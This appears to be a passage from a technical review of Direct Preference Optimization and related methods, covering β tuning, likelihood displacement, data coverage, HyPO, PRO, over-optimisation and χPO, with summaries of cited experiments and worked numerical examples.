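From the end of the first epoch, the two runs' validation losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other. Early on, the margin grows at about the same rate in both runs. The run with the larger β reaches a given value of βΔ sooner, so the push on its margin weakens first. The run with the smaller β later catches up in βΔ, but by then its margin is about twice as large as the other run's. In this experiment, the smaller-β policy moved further from the reference model and also gave clearly worse answers, as judged by Qwen2.5-14B.

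The losses do not always coincide. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the validation losses of two settings matched this way differed by up to 0.03, and their training losses also stayed apart. One policy's KL was still roughly two to three times the other's.

A developer therefore cannot choose β by comparing validation losses. At a margin of 50, the same policy has a loss of 0.47 with β = 0.01 and 0.31 with β = 0.02. The comparison needs a measure that does not contain β, such as the KL on fresh samples or the quality of the responses.

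### Separating β from the step size

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide by β, which gives the centred-softplus loss:

(1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−βΔ))/2].

Neither operation changes which policy minimises the loss. The slope becomes −σ(−βΔ), so its initial size is 1/2 for every β. Under the same stopping model, with a tolerance τ below 1/2, the final margin is (1/β) · ln(1/τ − 1). This always rises as β falls, so there is no peak or dead zone. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, whose slope stays at −1/2 however large the margin becomes. Kruzhilov found training at β = 0 less stable than at any positive value and does not recommend it as a default.

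With SGD, the new loss should take the same steps as DPO if the learning rate is multiplied by β, and the experiments support this. On HelpSteer3 at β = 0.01, with eight seeds for each loss, the length-controlled win rate was 55.5% for centred softplus and 54.7% for DPO, a difference well within the variation between seeds. On UltraFeedback, the training losses for the two matched settings separated, ending at −17.5 and −9.0 in a three-epoch run, while the ordinary DPO losses overlapped.

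The new loss therefore makes tuning easier and the loss curve more informative, but it does not produce a better policy than a well-tuned DPO run. It still has no finite minimum when labels are unanimous.

### The Adam optimiser and the Olmo 3 experiment

Another experiment seems at first to contradict the HelpSteer3 results. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained the supervised fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, on about 209,000 preference pairs for one epoch. They tried seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002 and measured the average score on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, losing almost all of its performance at β = 0.002. A small β evidently changed this policy a lot, whereas in Kruzhilov's model a small enough β hardly changes the policy.

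Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the optimiser. Dutulescu and colleagues used an 8-bit version of AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. If β multiplies every gradient, it also multiplies that estimate, and the two factors cancel. β then matters only inside σ, where a smaller β lets the gradient keep widening the margin until it is larger.

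The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant in Adam's formula, usually 10⁻⁸, outweighs Adam's estimate of their size. Kruzhilov calculates that at the start of training this happens at a β of about 10⁻⁵ for one model and below 10⁻⁶ for another, and at even smaller values later in training. The lowest β in the Olmo experiment, 0.002, is about 200 times the higher of these two values.

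Kruzhilov's AdamW runs fit this explanation. On UltraFeedback, policies trained with β at or below 10⁻⁶ stayed near the reference model, while a policy trained with β = 0.001 clearly learned. On HelpSteer3, with the centred-softplus loss, β = 0.002 changed the policy more than β = 0.015. So with SGD the distance from the reference model peaks at a moderately small β, while with Adam it should keep increasing as β falls through the range developers use.

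The learning rate may account for some of the collapse too. Dutulescu and colleagues updated all the model's weights and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ throughout the sweep. With a lower rate or fewer steps, DPO training at β = 0.002 might have ended before the policy got worse. They also reported benchmark scores rather than KL divergences. The scores show that the policy got worse, so it probably moved far from the reference model, but they don't measure how far.

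### Why a small β damages the policy

Dutulescu and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to DPO lowering the probability of the whole rejected response. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps, and DPO makes all of them less likely too. With a small β, the probabilities keep falling for longer.

Their method, GAW-PO, gives every token of the rejected response its own weight. It first computes the direction in which a training step would move the model's parameters to make that token more likely. It then compares this with the corresponding directions for the chosen response in the same pair and for the average chosen response in the dataset. A token whose direction agrees with either gets a lower weight, since penalising it would also tend to make chosen responses less likely. The weights stay fixed during training.

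At β = 0.1 the gain was small, with an average score of 42.0 for GAW-PO, 41.0 for DPO and 39.9 for the model before preference training. But GAW-PO kept improving as β fell, and at β = 0.002 it averaged 47.8, more than DPO achieved at any β in the sweep. So a low β does not have to ruin a policy, and the best value depends on how the loss treats each token as well as on the reference model.

The weights also shrink the total penalty on the rejected response, an effect that depends little on which tokens are useful. By the method's formula, every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, while every token of the chosen response counts in full. In ordinary DPO, the loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount. If the rejected response counts only half, such a fall raises the loss, so GAW-PO discourages the policy from making both responses less likely. Dutulescu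 and colleagues found that random and uniform weights with the same average did worse than their own. The choice of tokens therefore matters, but the smaller total penalty could still account for some of the stability.

### Settings used in practice

Dutulescu and colleagues describe a β of about 0.1 as common practice, which is at the upper end of the 0.01–0.1 range that Slocum and colleagues reported. On Olmo 3, with their learning rate, a β of 0.1 kept the model closer to the reference than necessary. Learning rates vary much more than β between experiments.

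| Model and data | Optimiser | Weights trained | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic dialogues | Adam | all | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, filtered Olmo preference data | 8-bit AdamW | all | 10⁻⁵ | 0.002 to 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | AdamW | LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ to 0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | SGD | LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0005 to 0.3 |

Even among the Adam-type runs, the learning rate differs by a factor of 20. SGD and Adam learning rates are not comparable, because Adam rescales the gradients. Readers can therefore infer little about how far a policy moved from a reported β of 0.1 unless they also know the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps.

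β does not have the same effect on the step size in every method, either. In IPO, the initial push is 1/β, so lowering β makes the first steps larger. With SGD, a developer who moves from DPO to IPO and reduces β at the same learning rate changes the speed of training in the opposite direction from the one DPO would lead them to expect.

### Varying β by batch, pair or token

A single β may not suit all the data. Suppose a parameter s measures how noisy the labels are, so that one response beats another with probability σ(reward difference/s). Kruzhilov shows that if the KL penalty in J has coefficient λ, the β in the DPO loss equals λ/s. Only this ratio can be inferred from the data. A developer who wants the same KL penalty everywhere would therefore still need a smaller β for pairs with noisier labels.

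Several methods adjust β during training. β-DPO (2024) adjusts it for each batch, based on data quality and example difficulty. ε-DPO, from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), adjusts it for each preference pair.

Varying β by pair also changes how much each pair counts. At the start of training, a pair with β = 0.1 has twice the loss gradient with respect to its margin as a pair with β = 0.05. Adam cannot remove this difference because it rescales the batch's combined gradient, not each pair's contribution. A method that varies β by pair may therefore work partly because it emphasises certain pairs, rather than because it sets a better penalty. Dividing each pair's loss by its own β would help separate the two effects.

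*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) starts from a version of J with a separate KL coefficient β_t for each token, and defines the token's credit as c_t = β/β_t. In the loss, this credit multiplies the token's implicit reward. A small network computes the credit from the size of the implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. Tokens with large rewards are meant to get more credit, and tokens where the reference model is uncertain are meant to get less, because their rewards are noisier. The credits within a response always average 1.

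Zhao and colleagues recompute the credits throughout training because the important tokens change. In one run, only about a third of the tokens that ranked in the top fifth by credit early in training still ranked there at the end. A version with fixed credits barely improved on DPO.

The loss is only loosely connected with a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normalising constants that cancel in DPO no longer cancel when β_t varies, so the loss only approximates the objective they began with. Their definition of credit also appears to be inverted. In their formula, the reward of a token is β_t times its log-probability ratio, so the multiplier should be β_t/β, not β/β_t. If the standard β is 0.1 and every β_t is 0.05, the method should reduce to DPO with β = 0.05, but multiplying by β/β_t gives DPO with β = 0.2. The averaging step would reset every credit to 1 in this uniform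 case, but it does not correct the inversion when credits differ. Zhao and colleagues say that a high credit lets the policy move further from the reference model at that token. If so, the likelier reason is that the token receives a larger share of the gradient.

The results are mixed. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with labels from the ArmoRM reward model, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.8% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it won 43.3%, against 36.2% for DPO. But on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, it scored 6.9 out of 10, below both DPO (8.2) and the model before preference training (7.9). With labels from a different reward model, PairRM, Se-DPO again beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard but scored lower on MT-Bench.

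## Responses that appear in no pair

No setting of β, whether for a batch, a pair or a token, determines how DPO divides probability among the responses that nobody compared.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data compare only A and B. The policies in the table all make A ten times as likely as B, so they have the same relative margin, 2.3, and the same DPO loss, 0.585 at β = 0.1.

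| Probabilities of A, B, C | Reverse KL |
|---|---|
| 0.664, 0.066, 0.269 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.01, 0.001, 0.989 | 1.54 |

The policy at the top has the lowest reverse KL of any policy with this margin. The policy at the bottom almost always answers C, which could be excellent or nonsense, since no labeller judged it. The problem is larger in a real language model, where the two labelled responses usually have a tiny share of the total probability and the rest belongs to responses that, like C, no one has labelled.

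### Can RLHF reach the same policies?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which DPO can reach a policy that RLHF cannot. The reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only label prefers the first response to the second. If the policy gives those two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log[1 + (b/a)^β]. The loss is zero for any policy with b = 0 and a above zero, including (0.1, 0, 0.9). RLHF's optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so the third response stays at zero whatever its reward, and RLHF produces (1, 0, 0).

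From this they concluded that every policy RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but not the reverse. The first part holds generally, because the implicit reward of such a policy fits the labels as well as the learned reward does. The converse fails only because the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero. Language models give every text some probability, so every policy is optimal for some reward function, namely its own implicit reward. If the third response's reference probability were 10⁻²⁰, RLHF at β = 0.1 would also favour it over the first by nine to one, provided its learned reward were about 4.8 points higher.

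In practice, results depend heavily on how each method handles errors about responses outside the data. Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and a separate reward model overrated some responses that the pairs did not cover, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses unlikely because it samples from the policy throughout training and applies the KL penalty to those samples.

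### How much the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* formalises this contrast in a theorem about coverage. It assumes that the pairs come from the reference model and measures the reward's accuracy by ε, its average squared error on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the reward is the implicit one.

Global coverage means that some constant C_global satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_global

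for every policy, prompt and response. Since a policy may put all its probability on any one response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_global. Local coverage requires the same kind of bound, C_local, only for policies within a certain reverse KL of the reference model. If π* maximises the KL-penalised objective J, the shortfalls of the two methods are

DPO: J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_global · √ε)

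RLHF: J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) = O(C_local · √ε).

A small reward error on the reference model's responses guarantees a good DPO policy only if the data cover everything any policy might write, whereas for RLHF the data need to cover only what policies near the reference model might write. Coverage matters because each policy is judged on its own responses, where the error can be larger than on the reference model's responses by a factor of up to π/π_ref.

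If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, RLHF limits the ratio π/π_ref. At RLHF's optimum this ratio equals exp(r/β)/Z, which is at most exp(2R/β), so the reverse KL is at most 2R/β. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), which rises with the ratio.

To show that DPO needs global coverage, the paper again uses three responses, the third with a reference probability of zero. At β = 0.1, lowering the implicit rewards of the first two responses by 0.01 each from their values under the optimal policy moves about 9.5% of each one's probability to the third. The margin between the first two is unchanged, so the DPO loss stays at its minimum, but the reverse KL is infinite and J is minus infinity. IPO fails in the same way.

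Global coverage technically holds for a language model, but with a constant so large that the guarantee is useless. A second construction in the paper's appendix does not need the zero. Suppose all responses are equally good, but DPO overestimates the reward of one response by 10, and the reference model writes that response once in 10,000 times. The average squared error is only 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the policy writes that response almost every time, with a reverse KL of about 9 and a forward KL of about 91.

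Bounding the reward reduces this risk but does not remove it. If a reward model overrated the same response by only 1, RLHF's optimum at β = 0.1 would still produce it 69% of the time. The theorem shows that local coverage is enough for RLHF when C_local is reasonably small, but a KL limit alone does not ensure that it is. Explicit pessimism, which values a response lower when the data say little about it, would need the data to cover only the optimal policy, but the algorithm known in 2024 required too much computation for language models.

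### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss allows a policy to move probability to C but does not require it. If plain gradient descent adjusts a separate score for each response, it raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), training passes through (0.79, 0.08, 0.13) when Δ reaches 2.3, so C has lost probability. The outcome also depends on how the policy is parameterised and optimised. In a simulation in *The Importance of Online Data*, probability still moved to the uncovered responses even though responses shared no features. In a neural network, updating the scores of A and B also changes C's.

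*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the preference loss falls. The bag-of-words model of Fisch and colleagues showed one way this can happen. Razin and colleagues found that it can occur even with a single training prompt and one-token responses. They tested this by training three language models with DPO on each of ten prompts separately. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes".

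This happens because a language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector and a vector representing the text so far. To widen the margin, training moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and the vectors have a single coordinate that measures negativity, with values of 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so training makes the text vector less negative. A step of 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The margin grows, but the model becomes more likely to answer "Yes", the opposite of the chosen answer.

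With longer responses, the vectors for the text at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues sum these vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The result, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, grouped by CHES score. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the sets with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict the effect.

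Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and refusals were labelled as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusals less.

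A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a fault. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and data that compare only the first two. The two reward weights are swapped in the published example. With the weights corrected, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the best response is missing from the data. Because the policy scores responses through their features, learning the margin between the first two also determines the score of the third. At β = 10, DPO takes a uniform reference model to (0.20, 0.31, 0.49). The second response usually wins its comparisons, but its probability falls from 1/3 to 0.31 because the third response, which is better, gains probability.

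### The gradient argument

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains the same pattern using the gradients of the loss with respect to π_w and π_l, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The two gradients have opposite signs, and the one for the rejected response is π_w/π_l times as large. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the probability of the rejected response. As π_l approaches zero with β below 1, the gradient for the chosen response vanishes and that for the rejected response grows without limit. Yan and colleagues infer that training turns into suppressing rejected responses. Chosen responses then lose probability too, because they share words with the rejected ones, and the probability spreads to text outside the data.

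The imbalance comes partly from the choice of variable. The two gradients are equal and opposite at every stage when taken with respect to log-probabilities, which are closer to what a network adjusts. The finding that reward models have balanced gradients also depends on this choice, because it comes from differentiating their loss with respect to the rewards. DPO's gradients are balanced too when taken with respect to its implicit rewards. The similarity between responses therefore explains displacement better than the ratio of gradients does.

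Their simulation shows the pattern they describe. A small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts, and two of the ten responses never appeared in a pair. The preferred responses gained probability at first but later lost it to those two. The effect was weakest when the starting policy already gave both responses in a pair a fairly high probability, as it would if it had written them.

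This led Yan and colleagues to test how the source of the pairs affects the results. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using either the model's own answers or outside ones. In the outside pairs, the chosen answers were textbook solutions and the rejected answers came from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the share of answers that received full marks from GPT-4.

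| Source of the pairs | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both answers from the model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen from outside, rejected from the model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Chosen from the model, rejected from outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both from outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The model's own answers worked best at both sizes, but by less than a point for the larger model. Yan and colleagues also tried a smaller β for the rejected response than for the chosen one, so that the loss rises if both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. This did better than standard DPO on the mathematics problems. On a poetry task with the chosen response's β at 0.1, quality stopped improving consistently once the rejected response's β fell below about 0.08.

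### Measuring the KL on the policy's own responses

The most direct correction is to put the missing penalty back. *The Importance of Online Data* proposes hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimises

DPO loss + λ · KL(π || π_ref).

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then samples new responses from the current policy and uses log(π/π_ref) for each as a penalty. These samples need no labels or reward model. If the policy has begun to generate some text much more often than the reference model would, that text is likely to appear among the samples, and the update makes it less probable. The forward KL in EXPO can miss such text.

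The added term determines how the policy divides the probability that the labels leave unconstrained. Suppose the only label prefers A to B and the reference model is again (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, minimising the combined loss still sends B's probability to zero, where the reverse KL is finite. But the combined loss has its minimum at (0.67, 0, 0.33), which keeps the reference model's ratio of A to C.

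The original experiments trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

With this λ, a KL of 50 adds only 0.005 to a loss that starts at 0.69, yet the penalty cut the KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger. DPO's KL also rose more than HyPO's when training continued for five epochs. HyPO still won less often than PPO did in a comparable experiment, so the missing penalty is not the only difference between DPO and RLHF. A learned reward model may also generalise better to new responses.

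A second experiment trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But here HyPO also penalised long responses, so the KL term may not account for all of its advantage over DPO.

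Sampling made training much slower. On four GPUs, the summarisation runs took one to two hours with DPO and four to five with HyPO. On eight GPUs, an epoch on the chat data took 3 hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO.

### Restoring the regulariser without sampling

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, look for the missing regularisation inside the DPO loss itself. Suppose a share p of the labels favours one response in a pair, and write z for βΔ. Because log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the average DPO loss splits into two parts:

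−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z) = −(p − ½)z − ½[log σ(z) + log σ(−z)].

The optimiser term, −(p − ½)z, depends on the labels and pushes the margin towards the more popular response without limit. The rest of the loss is the regulariser, which is lowest at z = 0, where the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two responses. Up to a constant, the regulariser is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z).

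The regulariser doesn't use labels, so it can apply to any pair of responses. If it covered every possible pair, it would be lowest only when the policy equalled the reference model. DPO applies it only to pairs in the data, so it constrains only how much the ratio π/π_ref differs between the two responses in each of those pairs. Guo and colleagues proved that with the full regulariser, any optimum gives all unlabelled responses the same ratio. Responses that labellers prefer get a higher ratio than this, and those they reject get a lower one.

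Summing over every pair of possible responses is out of the question, so their method, PRO, treats all the responses outside the pair as one "hyper-response", H. Its probability is simply 1 − π(y_w|x) − π(y_l|x), which needs no sampling. If r_w, r_l and r_H are the implicit rewards of the chosen response, the rejected response and H, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l) − ½[log σ(r_w − r_H) + log σ(r_H − r_w)] − ½[log σ(r_l − r_H) + log σ(r_H − r_l)].

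The appendix prints this formula without its leading minus sign. The bracketed terms keep both labelled responses near H, so the loss has a finite minimum even with one label. At that minimum, r_w is about 0.76 above r_H and r_l is about 0.76 below it, so Δ is about 1.5/β. In the running example at β = 1, the optimal policy is (0.69, 0.15, 0.16). For a real language model at β = 0.1, where H holds almost all the probability, the optimal policy multiplies the chosen response's probability by about 1,900 and divides the rejected one's by the same factor.

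PRO fixes the total probability of H but not how the policy divides it among the responses in H. This is enough in the three-response example, where H contains only C. In a language model, H contains nearly everything the model might write and has a probability close to 1 before and after training, so Guo and colleagues set r_H to zero in all their reported experiments. They consider the policy's freedom to redistribute probability within H a minor problem, because nearly every unlabelled response starts with a tiny probability. But the policy could replace most of its usual output with worse text without changing the loss. PRO's safeguard is to penalise the policy when both labelled responses lose much probability, which probably protects similar text as well.

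They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several values of β and reported each method's best results.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | PRO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 8.7 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 4.3 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions (%) | 2.4 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| ARC, science questions (%) | 51.5 | 61.8 | 61.3 |

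The implicit rewards of the chosen responses rose and then steadily declined under DPO, but stayed positive under PRO. When Pythia 6.9B was trained on Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer and its win rate fell during training, while PRO's answer length and win rate barely changed. KL divergences were not reported.

PRO can also learn from single responses marked good or bad. Its β determines how quickly the pull towards the reference model reaches its maximum, and α, a separate coefficient on the regulariser, determines how strong that maximum is. In one experiment with single responses, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good examples, and the trained model repeated meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 did not fix this, but raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 lifted the win rate to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% on the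 full dataset.

### Do fresh samples remove the problem?

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but collects new labelled pairs from the current policy during training. If the policy becomes more likely to produce C, C begins to appear in the new pairs, and labellers can label it as the worse response. Sampling pairs only once, before training, doesn't allow this correction. In the refusal experiment, all the responses came from the model itself, and it still became less safe.

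*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why repeated sampling helps. With a large enough batch, each update moves the policy to a region where its own samples cover the target better, so the next round of data is more informative. The proof covers Bradley-Terry preferences and policies whose scores are linear in fixed features. In that setting, a learner restricted to samples from the initial policy needs far more data. In the experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO and kept improving from round to round, consistent with the theory.

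Other recent results are less favourable to on-policy data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2026) found the model's own samples three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It suggests that alignment has an early stage, in which a model benefits from diverse data, and a later one, in which quality matters more. A model that rarely writes good answers cannot supply itself with good examples, however often it samples. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) found that, in theory, RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each do best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is unable to represent what it needs to learn.

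The other obstacle is the time and labelling that new responses require. Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it. Online DPO also needs a person or a model to label each new pair. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2025) tries to reduce this labelling by combining existing pairs with a limited amount of online exploration. HyPO needs new samples but no labels for them. However, its penalty treats a good new answer and a bad one alike if the reference model was equally unlikely to write them.

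## Over-optimisation and stronger penalties

A model trained with DPO often improves and then gets worse while its training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they first studied it closely in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold-standard score while optimising against the second model. DPO has no separate reward model to optimise against, so it was not obvious that over-optimisation would occur there too.

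### How quality changes with distance from the reference model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure over-optimisation in DPO and related methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

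For all three losses, the win rate rose with reverse KL and then fell. Runs that allowed a large KL did best after a quarter of the first epoch. Training had not yet repeated any pair by then, so repeated passes cannot have caused the decline.

They described the curve with a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF. If d is the square root of the reverse KL, quality follows

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

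where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is e times as large, or when the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise and fall but not this exact shape.

DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO ended at a lower KL for the same β and deteriorated less, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from the reference model and began to deteriorate almost immediately. Its implicit rewards also followed response length more closely than those of the larger models. A length penalty changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline.

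Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate. The probability of the chosen responses was not a simple predictor either, because win rates improved at first as this probability fell and declined only later.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained it on summaries for two epochs, using a larger model for both the labels and the final judgements. At β = 0.01, DPO and several corrected versions of it peaked after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as their KL kept rising.

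### Replacing the logarithm

A developer can try to prevent this decline by choosing a divergence that penalises large changes more heavily. f-DPO allows this by replacing the logarithm with the f′ of the chosen divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists forward KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the α-divergences among the options. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which introduced f-DPO, found that reverse KL usually aligned models best but reduced the variety of their responses, so the choice of divergence involves a trade-off even without over-optimisation.

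In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that reverse KL is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses.

The chi-squared divergence cannot simply replace KL in the derivation. Its derivative, u − 1, is defined at u = 0, so the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the formula that recovers rewards from the policy then fails. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term to prevent this. The combined function is f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, its derivative is u + log u, and the loss on a pair becomes

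−log σ( β[u_w + log u_w] − β[u_l + log u_l] ),

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. In code, this changes one line of DPO.

The extra term makes a large difference when u is large. If a response's reward divided by β is 10, then before normalisation the KL-penalised optimum multiplies its reference probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. χPO multiplies it by about 8, the solution of u + log u = 10. In general, the largest ratio grows exponentially with reward/β under KL but only about linearly under χPO.

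### Why the chi-squared divergence measures uncertainty

If ε is again the learned reward's average squared error on the reference model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most

√(C_π · ε), where C_π = Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x).

The coefficient C_π measures how well the reference model's responses cover the policy's. It equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so penalising that divergence limits how much an error in the reward can grow.

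In the earlier example, the reference model writes a response once in 10,000 times, and the reward for that response is overestimated by 10. For a policy that always writes it, C_π is 10,000 and the bound is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which equals the overestimate. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty on that policy is only 0.92, while the chi-squared penalty is about 500. The χPO optimum therefore writes the response only about 1% of the time.

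The stronger penalty also suppresses rare responses that are good. If the response really were better by 10, χPO would still generate it only 1% of the time, because the penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference model, whatever its true quality.

### What χPO guarantees

χPO has a single-policy guarantee, which means the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any comparison policy π* that the data cover well, however poorly they cover other policies. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee, which requires global coverage.

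For χPO, with β tuned suitably, the shortfall in average reward is at most a multiple of

√(C_π* · log|Π| / n),

where n is the number of pairs and |Π| is the number of policies the network can express. To match π* to within a fixed tolerance, the number of pairs must therefore grow in proportion to C_π*.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. In one version of their example, a safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. Two rare responses, one excellent (reward 1) and one bad (reward 0), each have a reference probability of 0.005. The fourth response is common and bad. A policy that always gives the safe response has a coverage coefficient of 2, while one that always gives the same rare response has a coefficient of 200.

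A dataset of 100 pairs has about a 13% chance of containing neither rare response. The labels then cannot show which of the two is excellent, and the learned reward may favour the wrong one. With that mistaken reward and β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad rare response 60% of the time and the safe one 40%, while χPO gives the bad one 3% of the time and the safe one 93%. A larger β helps DPO, but it never gives the safe response more than about 83% of the time, while χPO reaches about 96% at β = 0.07.

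In this example, DPO also lowers the safe response's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, although labellers usually prefer it in the pairs they see. This drop comes from an error about a response that appears in no pair.

The example assumes that the learner guesses wrongly. If the learner were equally likely to guess right, the average reward at β = 0.1 would be about 0.50 for DPO and 0.48 for χPO. Pessimism protects against a wrong guess but gives up the gain from a right one. This is probably a sensible trade for language models, since most unfamiliar text is worse than what the reference model writes.

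### The assumptions and the role of clipping

The guarantee requires Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and pairs sampled from the reference model. The network must also be able to represent the optimum of the mixed KL and chi-squared objective. The bound's constant factor grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on C_π*, which is unknown. A β chosen without knowing C_π* gives a weaker bound, proportional to C_π* instead of its square root.

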